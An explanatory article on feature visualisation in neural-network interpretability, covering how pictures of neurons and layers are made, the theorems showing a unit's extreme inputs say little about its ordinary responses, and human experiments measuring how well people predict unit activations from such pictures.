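# Misleading pictures of neurons and layers in neural networks

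## What a picture of a neuron or a layer claims to show

An artificial neural network is a program that uses a long chain of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in that arithmetic, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs are mostly right on a large set of examples. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, contains about 60 million such numbers, and a person would learn almost nothing about how the program recognises a cat by reading them.

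Interpretability researchers try to find out what trained networks have learned and how they produce their outputs. One of their older methods is to pick a single neuron or a layer of neurons and make a picture of the inputs it responds to. If a neuron's picture is full of dog faces, that directly supports only the claim that the neuron responds to those faces. Calling the neuron a dog detector is sometimes correct, but it makes other claims that the picture doesn't directly support.

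### Units, layers and activations

A neuron multiplies each number in its input x by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, the output is ReLU(Wx + b), where W holds the weights, b is the bias and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Some networks use a different function in place of ReLU. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

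Suppose an image has four pixels, two on the left and two on the right. Each pixel's value is its difference from average grey, so positive values are brighter and negative values are darker. Neuron A has weights of 1 for the left pixels and −1 for the right pixels, with a bias of −0.5. Neuron B has a weight of 0.5 for every pixel and a bias of 0.5. If the left pixels are 0.4 and 0.3 and the right pixels are −0.4 and −0.3, each pair contributes 0.7 to A, and the bias brings A's output to 0.9.

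| Image | Left pixels | Right pixels | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright left, dark right | 0.4, 0.3 | −0.4, −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Dark left, bright right | −0.4, −0.3 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Even grey | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The number that a neuron outputs for a given input is its activation. In a layer of two neurons, A responds to an edge with the bright side on the left, and B responds to overall brightness. The layer's activations are (0.9, 0.5) for an image of that edge, and (0, 0.5) for both an edge with the bright side on the right and plain grey. A later layer that receives only these two numbers can't distinguish the last two images.

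Image networks usually apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, which yields a grid of activations called a channel. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) examines an AlexNet-like network whose fifth layer has 256 channels of 13 by 13 activations, or 43,264 numbers for each image. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) notes that "unit" in this literature means either a single neuron or a whole channel. Researchers commonly average over a channel's grid to get a single number.

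### How researchers make the pictures

The simplest method is to run every image in a dataset through the network, record the unit's activation for each one, and display the images with the highest values, often nine of them, as the unit's top examples. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) points out that this method does not settle how many images to keep, and that looking at the images may not reveal which part of each one caused the high activation.

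They then observed that nothing confines the search to images that already exist. One can treat the pixels themselves as the unknowns and look for the image that makes the activation as high as possible. The result is a feature visualisation. In its general form the search is for

x* = arg max over x of [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where a(x) is the unit's activation for image x, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less like a photograph, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty is one kind of regulariser, a rule added to the search so that the result looks less like noise. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the sum of the squared pixel values for R, and for a(x) the score that the network gives to a class such as "goose". Erhan and colleagues had no penalty term but held the overall size of the image fixed.

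The search starts from random pixels and proceeds by gradient steps. The gradient gives, for each pixel, how fast the quantity in brackets would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter, and each step moves all the pixels a short way in the direction of the rise. Suppose R is the sum of squares and λ is 0.5. For neuron A, the activation contributes A's weights, (1, 1, −1, −1), to the gradient, while the penalty pulls each pixel towards zero by its current value. The search starts from the noise (0.2, 0.5, −0.1, 0.1), for which A outputs 0.2. A step of half the gradient leads to (0.6, 0.75, −0.55, −0.45) and an activation of 1.85. The next step raises the activation to about 2.7, and the search settles at (1, 1, −1, −1), where the activation is 3.5, nearly four times the best value in the table.

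That end point is a copy of the neuron's own weights. Erhan and colleagues noted that in the first layer of a network generally, the pattern that most excites a neuron is proportional to its weights. Halving λ in the example doubles the picture's contrast without changing the neuron, so even here the result depends partly on a number the researcher chose.

In deeper layers there is no such shortcut, and different starting noise may lead to different pictures. The methods are also more elaborate, because without extra steps the search tends to end in high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but shows nothing recognizable. Yosinski and colleagues alternated each gradient step with a small clean-up of the image, such as a slight blur. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, took 2,560 steps per picture and randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the image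 by small amounts at each step.

For a whole layer, the usual aim is to match activations rather than maximise them. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, took a photograph x₀, recorded the layer's activations Φ(x₀), and adjusted a noise image x to minimise ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x), the squared distance between the two sets of activations plus a weighted regulariser. The answer need not be unique. In the four-pixel example, a search for an image that gives (0, 0.5) could end at the dark-to-bright edge or at plain grey. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed five different reconstructions of one photograph from the 1,000 numbers near the end of a network, all practically equivalent for that network. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a second network to turn activations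 back into images, and recovered colours and rough contours even from the higher layers. Another way to picture a layer is to compress each input's activations to two numbers and plot the inputs as dots on a map, which doesn't produce an image of what the layer responds to.

### From Erhan to Olah

Maps of this general kind are the oldest of these pictures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces them to Jeffrey Elman's 1991 work, which followed the internal state of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. Feature visualisation dates from the 2009 report by Erhan and colleagues, who worked with handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They thought the pattern that most excites a unit "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". To their surprise, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same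 pattern for a given unit. The agreement broke down with 20-by-20-pixel patches, and they doubted that a unit high up in a network for large images would have any simple representation.

The method spread anyway once networks began to classify large photographs well. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) projected the activity of intermediate layers back into image form and used what they saw to design a more accurate network, which is a fair argument that such pictures can be useful. Simonyan and colleagues made pictures of whole classes in the same year. Much of the later work went into better regularisers, and the pictures became much more attractive. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published a visualisation of every channel in GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier also known as InceptionV1.

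As the pictures developed, the claims made about them grew. Google Research's blog post announcing *Feature Visualization* (2017) stated that it was now possible to visualise what every neuron in the network "detects". But the article itself warned that feature visualisation alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". The article still helped to found the research programme now known as mechanistic interpretability, which has since moved largely to language models.

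### Four claims in one picture

One channel in the network of Yosinski and colleagues has nine top examples that all show dog faces. A person who sees them is likely to come away with four beliefs at once:

1. Excitation: these images give the unit a high activation.
2. Ordinary response: on ordinary inputs the unit responds to dog faces, and not much to other things.
3. Use: the network relies on the unit for dog faces when it produces its output.
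4. Shared distinction: the line between what the unit responds to and what it does not is the line that people would draw between dog faces and everything else.

The picture almost certainly shows something that excites the unit, because the procedure computes the activation and selects for it. However, a gradient search can stop at a local peak, so the picture shows a very exciting input but not necessarily the most exciting one. The unit also responds to the whole image, while the viewer usually names only one part of it. For example, a photograph of a dog may also contain a lawn. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think the main advantage of feature visualisation over top examples is that it separates causes from things that merely accompany them, since the search adds only what raises the activation.

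The images that excite a unit most do not establish how it responds to ordinary images. The dog-face channel also responded to flowers in a scene that Yosinski and colleagues showed the network, although none of its nine top examples contains a flower. Its feature visualisations did hint at them. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) warn in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that pictures of extremes can miss whatever takes a unit to, say, 70% of its maximum. *Curve Detectors*, a long study of one family of units in InceptionV1, uses separate experiments to test whether curves cause the units to respond, whether the units respond to many kinds of curves, and whether they respond to anything else.

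A picture of a neuron shows even less about how the network uses it. A neuron's activation depends only on the input and the weights leading up to it, while the network's use of that activation depends on the weights that come after. If every neuron in the next layer gave neuron A a weight of zero, A would have no effect on the output, but its pictures would stay the same. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 post about the follow-up to the GoogLeNet pictures, conceded that the earlier work had left out how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave seven arguments that certain units detect curves. One was based on feature visualisation, and another on how later units use the curve detectors. They say that a feature visualisation together with top examples already makes quite a strong case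 about what a unit detects. That seems reasonable for what excites the unit and, with enough examples, for how it ordinarily responds, but neither kind of picture shows whether or how the network uses the unit.

The shared distinction is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the viewer supplies it by choosing a word to describe the picture. The same group's *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020) mentions a unit whose activations track cats but which appears to respond to whiskers that point left. The word "cat" describes its top examples fairly well but wouldn't reliably predict its response to a photograph of a cat from behind. The problem is starker for layers, because two inputs that look entirely different to a person can give a layer the same activations, as with the edge and the plain grey above. Researchers build such inputs on purpose and call them model metamers.

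In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned of three similar assumptions that pictures of single neurons encourage: that the picture is representative of the neuron, that the neuron is responsible for a definite part of the task, and that the neuron is representative of the network. The first two correspond to the beliefs about ordinary response and use. Leavitt and Morcos also observed that a vivid image can make people feel strongly that they understand, whether or not the image is faithful, which helps explain why people form the four beliefs together.

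A defender of the pictures could reply that no careful researcher infers so much from one image. The overview of InceptionV1 says that a feature visualisation does not capture all of a neuron's behaviour, and compares it to a variable name in a computer program, a memorable label that replaces an arbitrary number. This is a sensible way to use the pictures, but a badly chosen variable name can cause programmers a lot of trouble, and it is hard to treat a picture of dog faces as an arbitrary label.

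### What makes a picture misleading

A picture is misleading if it causes a false belief about ordinary response, use or shared distinction, even if it accurately shows what it was made to show. Geirhos and colleagues use a different test for methods, calling a method unreliable if someone can change a unit's pictures without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. A method could pass that test and still leave people convinced that the network depends on a particular unit when it does not.

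A picture can mislead viewers in two ways. In false meaning, it makes a unit's role seem clearer or more important than it is. In false mixture, it makes a unit with one role look like a jumble, so the viewer wrongly concludes that the unit has several roles or none.

A single unit can be misread in both ways. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe one in GoogLeNet whose feature visualisation shows a pair of eyes under downward-curving edges, much like the top of a dog's head. When they had the search produce several different pictures, some had no eyes, and the common element turned out to be the texture of fur. The unit's dataset examples included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Someone who saw only the first picture would call the unit a dog-head detector, which is false meaning. Someone who saw the dogs and the spoon together, and did not think of texture, might wrongly call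 it a mixture of animals and cutlery. Not every odd assortment has such an explanation. Another unit in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues could find nothing that these have in common. They call such a unit a polysemantic neuron.

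## Why the input that excites a neuron most says little about the rest

A unit's activation is a function of its input, and a feature visualisation shows an input for which that function is very high. Someone who sees a picture of dog faces and concludes that the unit ignores cars is using one point of the function to infer the rest. In the theoretical part of *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues prove that the picture guarantees very little about the rest of the function unless the user already knows a good deal about the unit.

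The argument has three premises. First, a feature visualisation can at best show which inputs activate a unit most and least, and how strongly. Second, anyone who understands a unit can at least predict its activation on new inputs. Third, it is a mathematical fact that functions that behave very differently can have the same highest and lowest points.

The theory is generous to visualisation, because it assumes the user gets exactly the inputs that activate a neuron most and least. In practice, the search may stop at a local peak, and according to *Feature Visualization* it generally yields one very positive example, plus a very negative one if the researcher is creative.

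### Two units that share a picture

Consider an image of only two pixels, x on the left and y on the right, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two units:

f(x, y) = 0.9x + 0.1y

g(x, y) = 0.1x + 0.9y

| Image (x, y) | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Both black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Both mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both white (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Left white, right black (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Left black, right white (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

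Unit f depends almost entirely on the left pixel and g on the right one. Yet both reach the same maximum on the white image and the same minimum on the black one, so a search for the extremes returns the same two pictures for both. A person who sees those pictures can correctly infer that brightness raises the activation, but can't tell whether the image with only the left pixel white gives 0.9 or 0.1. A guess of 0.5 is off by 0.4 for either unit, and any other guess is further off for one of them. The same is true of other weights, since ax + (1 − a)y has the same extremes for every a between 0 and 1.

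### What the theorems prove

Φ(f) denotes the pictures that a method makes of a unit f. Geirhos and colleagues define an unreliable method in words as one for which Φ(f) ≠ Φ(f′) although the units f and f′ agree on the test data. The formula they give with this definition describes the converse, where Φ(f) = Φ(f′) although f and f′ differ on the data. The first fault means that something in the pictures is unrelated to how the unit ordinarily behaves. The second means that the pictures leave something out, as they do for the two-pixel units, and this omission is the fault that the theorems concern.

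In the theory an input x is any list of numbers between 0 and 1, activations also lie between 0 and 1, and the picture of a unit is

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max),

the two extreme inputs and the activations there. The user applies some rule D to the picture and gets a prediction for every input. D can be a formula, a program or a person's judgement; the proofs assume nothing about it. The error ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ is the largest miss on any input.

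The baseline in Proposition 1 is to always guess the value halfway between f_min and f_max. The error of this rule is at most (f_max − f_min)/2 for every function, and the rule uses only the two activations, not the images.

By Theorem 1, no rule has a better guarantee. Take any rule D and any function f from one of several broad classes, including neural networks. The same class contains a function f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

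‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2.

The proof uses two functions of a single pixel. One stays at 0 until the pixel reaches 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1. The other rises in a straight line to 1 by the time the pixel reaches 0.5, then stays there. Both are lowest at black and highest at white, but at mid-grey (0.5) one is 0 and the other is 1, so any prediction for mid-grey is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The flat stretches tie with the extremes, but tilting them slightly removes the ties and barely narrows the gap. The result holds even for someone who knows that the function never decreases and consists of two straight pieces, because both functions fit that description. It also holds for neural networks, because a large enough network can compute any such function exactly.

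Theorem 2 sets an easier task, in which the user only has to say whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Again, for every rule and every non-constant function, there is a function with the same picture and an input for which the rule gives the wrong answer. The same pair at the same mid-grey pixel proves this.

### From black boxes to straight lines

Geirhos and colleagues consider ten classes of function, which range from knowing nothing about the unit to knowing that it is constant. For each class, they ask whether a user with the picture can reliably predict f(x) exactly, predict it within a chosen error ε, or tell which extreme it is closer to.

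| What the user knows about f | Exact value | Within ε | Closer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a network that fits some data as well as possible | No | No | No |
| It changes at most L times as fast as its input, with L known (Lipschitz) | No | No | Only for small L |
| It consists of straight pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No | No |
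| It never falls, or never rises, as the inputs grow (monotonic) | No | No | No |
| It never lies above a straight line between two of its points (convex) | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant (affine) | No | No | No |
| It is a single input times a weight, plus a constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "No" means that every function in the class, apart from a few corner cases, shares its picture with a different function, and no rule works for both. These corner cases are more common among weighted sums. A "Yes" means that the picture determines every function in the class at every input.

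As the Lipschitz row shows, it helps to know a limit L on how quickly a unit's output can change. The pair of functions in the proof has to climb the whole range in half the distance between the extremes. Suppose a unit has a single input and its extremes, 0 and 0.8, lie a distance of 1 apart. If L is 1.6 or more, both functions are possible. If L is 0.8, the function has to be a straight line, so the picture determines it completely. Knowing that the function is convex also helps a little, because a convex function can't rise above the line from its minimum to its maximum. This reduces the error that no rule can avoid from half the range to a quarter.

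The row for weighted sums is the most striking because a neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum before its ReLU. The two-pixel units f and g belong to this row. One step of the published proof relies on the claim that any weighted sum with its minimum at (0, 0) can be recovered from its picture. f and g contradict that claim, but the "No" doesn't depend on that step. The proof rests on a minimum at (0, 1) and a maximum at (1, 0), which fit both x and 1 − y, even though these two functions differ by 1 at the white image.

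This row also depends on how the search keeps the image within bounds. In the theory each pixel has its own limits, so the search pushes every pixel that helps at all to full white. A penalty or a fixed overall size for the image, as in the searches by Erhan and colleagues, forces a trade-off between pixels. With half the sum of squared pixel values as the penalty, the search for f ends at (0.9, 0.1) and the search for g at (0.1, 0.9), which a viewer could easily tell apart. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation could make the peak informative for weighted sums. It doesn't do so for units in general, because one can change a nonlinear function far from its penalised peak without moving the peak.

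### Trained units are not arbitrary

The obvious objection is that these theorems describe a worst case, and they do so for both the input and the function.

The two-pixel units seem much less troublesome for typical inputs than for the worst one. If images are spread evenly over the square, a user who predicts (x + y)/2 correctly places the response above or below halfway for 78% of them, whether the unit is f or g. But the prediction can be much worse for other pairs of units that share a picture. Suppose one unit stays near its minimum until the input is almost identical to the picture, while the other rises at once and stays near its maximum almost everywhere. Their responses are on opposite sides of halfway for nearly every input, so any rule based on the picture is wrong about half the time or more for at least one of them. Predicting a unit's response from its picture, even for typical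 inputs, therefore also requires knowing which functions training tends to produce.

Erhan and colleagues took the agreement between their random starts as a sign that each unit had a single peak, and concluded that displaying the peak "provides a good characterization of what the unit does". That doesn't follow, because the narrow unit and the broad unit each have a single peak too, yet they respond differently to other inputs.

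A more general version of the objection comes from learning theory. Geirhos and colleagues compare their result to the "no free lunch" theorems, one of which states that every learning algorithm gets 50% of unseen examples right when averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that such theorems have little bearing on practice. Nearly all the problems in that average are patternless, meaning that no program much shorter than the data could reproduce them. But real datasets have short descriptions, and neural networks are biased towards simple functions. Even language models with random, untrained weights gave higher probability to number sequences that a short formula could generate. If training favours simple functions, perhaps the lookalikes in the proofs never occur.

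A preference for simplicity is a good reply to the no-free-lunch theorems because it rules out their hard cases, which are complicated. It is a weaker reply here because the lookalikes in Theorem 1 consist of two straight pieces, and g is exactly as simple as f. Geirhos and colleagues stress this and think ordinary training could easily learn such functions. They also concede that the lookalikes may be more or less likely depending on the training data, and that learning theory doesn't yet explain trained networks well enough to tell. Their row for trained networks doesn't settle the question, because a function qualifies if it is the best fit to some possible dataset, and the proof constructs that dataset instead of considering networks trained on photographs.

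They tested one consequence of the theory on 84 units of InceptionV1. If simple functions are easier to understand from their pictures, people should find units that behave more linearly easier to predict. Starting from each unit's 20 top photographs, they ran the search for 512 steps and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. People had tended to predict units better when the gradient turned less in the first few steps (a rank correlation of −0.36). The relation was weaker when all the steps were counted, and a second measure, how far the search strayed from a straight path, showed almost no correlation (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, which seems right, given that only one of the two measures supported the prediction, and only over part of the search.

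### Is prediction too much to ask?

One objection is that understanding doesn't require prediction. People understand plenty of things whose exact behaviour they can't forecast, and a researcher may want only a rough idea of what a unit is for. The theory partly allows for this, since it requires a person only to say which extreme an activation is closer to. Someone who can't tell whether a photograph activates a "dog unit" strongly or weakly hasn't learned much about the unit's ordinary responses. Researchers who explain units in words have a similar goal, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines as approximating the function from input to activation in terms a person can understand.

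The demand for a guarantee on every possible input is harder to defend. Most possible images are static that no camera would produce, and being wrong about all of them wouldn't matter to a user. For black boxes, the theorems would still hold even if they were restricted to photographs, because two functions can share their extremes and differ on any photographs in between. But a user who wants to be right about most photographs, and is willing to look at some of them, is in a much better position.

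### Examples between the extremes

In practice, people rarely look at a feature visualisation alone. *Feature Visualization* recommends checking predictions against dataset examples, which can cover the whole range of activations. One extra example is enough to identify a two-pixel unit, because the activation for (1, 0) is either 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the unit. A weighted sum over a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, and determining it completely would take 150,529 examples, although a rough idea takes far fewer.

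Looking at more of the inputs that excite a unit most adds limited information about the rest of its behavior. Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ greatly, even close to those peaks, so their argument also applies to a set of a unit's top photographs. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a unit responds to two dogs and a cat, but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Animal" and "pet" both score perfectly as explanations of the three images that activate it, and only images that don't activate it, such as the bear, show that "pet" fits better. They found that scoring an explanation on strongly activating inputs alone fails a basic check, because the score hardly changes when the explanation becomes far too general.

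Another remedy is to show how the activation changes around the peak. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, a page from Stanford's AI laboratory, shows a unit's best input along with directions in which the unit is invariant, which it presents as information the best input doesn't provide. These directions would help describe a unit whose activation falls quickly in some directions and slowly in others, but only near the peak.

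With randomly chosen inputs it is possible to prove something positive. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a method that picks the best label for a unit from a fixed list C by comparing the label with the unit's activations on n random inputs. Suppose the measure is agreement, the share of inputs on which the unit is on exactly when the label applies. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured agreement of every label on the list is within

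√( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

of its true value. With 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, that is 2.3 percentage points, and the label with the best measured agreement is at most 4.6 points worse than the best one on the list.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because every condition is different. The inputs are a random sample rather than the two extremes, the error is an average rather than the largest miss, and the guarantee concerns how well a label fits, not whether a good label exists. High agreement can also mean very little. In one of the simulations by Yan and colleagues, a unit is on for 5% of inputs and a rare label applies to 0.1%. They agree on 95% of inputs, nearly always because neither is present, yet the label applies to only 1.8% of the inputs that turn the unit on. A stricter measure that ignores inputs where both are absent reveals the poor fit, but only about 500 of 10,000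 images would then count towards the sample. Even so, the result shows that the lack of random sampling is a more serious problem with the nine top examples than their small number.

### When an observer guesses right

People who see a unit's feature visualisations do better than chance at choosing which of two photographs activates it more. Geirhos and colleagues reply to this apparent refutation that an observer's assumptions may happen to suit a particular unit. For example, someone who always assumes that the left pixel matters more will be right about f every time but wrong about g, and the visualisations don't show the difference between the two.

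They add that an observer who beats chance on one function must fall below chance on another. This is stronger than Theorem 2, which establishes only that the observer makes a mistake on some input. It is easy to show for unrestricted functions, because swapping the activations of the two photographs in each test, while leaving the extremes alone, makes every correct choice wrong. The reply leaves open whether trained networks contain such units. If they are rare, people's intuitions about pictures could be right most of the time without a theorem to back them, but observers still couldn't tell from the picture which kind of unit they are looking at.

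On their conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues advise using feature visualisation to explore and form hypotheses, and confirming those hypotheses by other means. Researchers who continue to develop feature visualisation have moved in the same direction. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) acknowledges the criticisms and recommends feature visualisation as a complement to other tools, partly because it can counter confirmation bias. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) selects the images that consistently activate a unit, uses them to form a hypothesis about the unit's concept, and then tests that hypothesis in a separate step. For the two-pixel units, the white picture would suggest that overall brightness drives the activation, and one image with a single white pixel would be enough to reject that hypothesis.

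## How often people misread a neuron from its pictures

The theorems don't establish how often pictures mislead people about units in trained networks. Since 2020, a group in Tübingen has measured this by showing people pictures of a unit and asking them to predict its response to photographs. People do well when the photographs produce the unit's highest or lowest responses, but much worse when the responses are only slightly less extreme.

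### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues ran the first such experiment on units inside a network. A participant sees nine images on one side of the screen that activate a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly, and nine on the other side that activate it very weakly. Between them are two photographs from ImageNet, the labelled photographs used to train the network. One is among the photographs that activate the channel most, and the other is among those that activate it least. The participant clicks on the one they think activates the channel more and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

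In the first experiment, ten people familiar with image networks judged 45 channels. They chose correctly in 82% of trials when the images at the sides were feature visualisations and in 92% when they were photographs. When they were correct, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and more confidently with photographs. With no images at the sides, they scored close to chance. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that feature visualisation did worse.

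Photographs may have an unfair advantage here, because the two test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural inputs. That is a good reply if the claim is about how a unit ordinarily responds. The result also counts against the view that feature visualisation isolates what causes a unit to respond, since people who had learned the cause should have been able to recognise it in a photograph.

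A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied the number of images shown at the sides. With a single strongly activating image, people scored about 65% if it was a synthetic feature visualisation and 73% if it was a photograph. With nine images at each side, as in the first experiment, they again scored high with photographs, at 91%, but only 72% with feature visualisations. The headline figure of 82% is therefore the higher of two results for feature visualisations displayed this way.

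Thirteen of the 23 people had no background in image networks, and they did about as well as the ten who did. Who picked the channels didn't matter much either. In the first experiment, researchers had previously singled out nine of the 45 channels as easy to interpret, most of them in *Feature Visualization*. People scored slightly higher on these nine, but the difference was significant only when Borowski and colleagues pooled both kinds of image. Nine channels are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the results don't suggest that published pictures are appealing mainly because they were carefully selected.

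All of these scores are close to a best case. Borowski and colleagues gave people unlimited time, told them after each trial whether they were right, and chose the most extreme photographs available, to find an upper limit on how helpful the pictures could be.

### From scores to rates

A score of 82% overstates how often the pictures helped, because a person who guesses is right half the time. Suppose people know the answer in a share k of trials and guess in the rest. Their score is then

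p = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2p − 1.

| Images at the sides | Score | Informed answers | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature visualisation | 65% | 30% | 70% |
| One photograph | 73% | 46% | 54% |
| Nine feature visualisations at each end, first experiment | 82% | 64% | 36% |
| The same, second experiment | 72% | 44% | 56% |
| Nine photographs at each end, first experiment | 92% | 84% | 16% |
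| The same, second experiment | 91% | 82% | 18% |

So with a single feature visualisation, which is how many publications present a unit, people had to guess in about 70% of trials.

The formula assumes that people who don't know the answer guess evenly, but a picture can also convince someone of the wrong answer. If this happens in a share m of trials, the score becomes k + (1 − k − m)/2, and 2p − 1 equals k − m. A score of 82% could then mean that people know the answer in 64% of trials and guess in the remaining 36%, or that they are right for good reasons in 82% and misled in the other 18%. The second case is more dangerous for someone who relies on the pictures, because people who guess often know they are guessing.

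An average score over many units doesn't show whether people lacked information or were misled. A score reliably below 50% on a single unit shows that some people were misled, because people who only lacked information would score about 50%. Even when the score is above 50%, some people may have been misled, but more were informed.

The results for individual channels in the first experiment don't show whether the pictures misled people. The lowest score was four correct answers out of ten, on one channel with feature visualisations and on another with photographs. Ten people guessing at random would get four or fewer right 38% of the time, so these scores are what one would expect if the pictures were merely unhelpful. On both channels, nine out of ten people chose correctly with the other kind of image. Borowski and colleagues thought that the hard channels had very diverse images, or features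 that match no common human concept.

### Covering part of a photograph

If a feature visualisation shows what causes a unit to respond, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the response changes when that cause is removed. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this on 18 channels of InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each partly covered by a square patch. They placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

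Fifty online workers took part in each of five conditions. They scored 60% without any pictures of the channel, 67 or 68% with feature visualisations, and 66 or 67% with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot. The two lead researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher on the same test, so carelessness among the workers can't explain much of the result.

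People scored 60% without pictures, so they can partly solve this task from general knowledge. Always choosing the copy where the patch hides less of the main object scores 63%, as does always choosing the copy where the patch covers the plainer region. By the formula above, people gave informed answers in 20% of trials without pictures and in 32 to 36% with them. The pictures therefore supplied the answer in only 12 to 16% of trials, and the kind of picture made no real difference.

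This result supports feature visualisation less strongly than the first task did, but the test is also less precise. The patch has a fixed size and shape, so it may cover only part of what drives the channel, or it may also cover unrelated parts of the image. People did better when the two copies differed more in activation, which suggests that some trials had no clear answer.

In the same experiment, people scored clearly below chance on one of the 18 channels, which makes it the best candidate for a misleading unit. The channel is in an early layer, and its strongest images have no obvious common feature. However, scores on most channels barely depended on whether people saw pictures, or which kind. If that is also true of this channel, people's errors came more from habits, such as assuming that the main object matters, than from its pictures.

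### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether networks larger than InceptionV1, a small network from 2014, are easier to read. Larger networks might be easier because a network with more units has less need to use one unit for several jobs, and networks that learn from more data make decisions more like those of people. The researchers tested nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million adjustable numbers, trained on 1 million to 400 million images. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of those responses passed all the checks for attention and effort. About 30 people judged each unit.

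With photographs at the sides, people scored around 80% on every network, which means they knew the answer in about 60% of trials and guessed in the rest. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Feature visualisations again helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers tried both. The researchers chose the study's size to detect gaps of about 10 points, so it could have missed smaller differences, but it doesn't support the idea that scale alone will make units readable.

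The more important result came from changing the two test photographs, which in the standard task are among the most and least activating in ImageNet's training set. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also took test photographs from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's activations, and from the matching percentiles at the low end. The images at the sides stayed the same.

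The 99th percentile is still extreme, since only 1% of photographs activate the unit more, although that is about 12,800 photographs in a set of 1.28 million. Yet scores with photographs at the sides dropped sharply, and scores with feature visualisations fell almost to 50%, which means people could hardly tell a photograph at the 99th percentile from one near the bottom of the unit's range. Scores with photographs fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy in the standard task were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

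The theory of extremes allows for this loss of predictive power away from the extremes, and here it occurs in trained networks. One could object that the harder task is unfair, because a unit may respond to one thing at its maximum and to another lower down, which would make the images at the sides irrelevant to the test. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the activations of the units they examined form a single smooth hump. That is only weak evidence, since two different causes can easily produce a smooth hump together, and the 15 units they plot come from InceptionV1, not from the two networks in the harder test. Even if the objection is right, the pictures still mislead a user who expects a unit's strongest images to describe its ordinary response.

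### What people learn from the weakest images

Some participants told Borowski and colleagues that they worked by elimination. If one of the two test photographs clearly resembled the weakly activating images, they chose the other. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this strategy helps. They repeated the two-choice task with two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what the unit responds to. Without elimination, people should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32.

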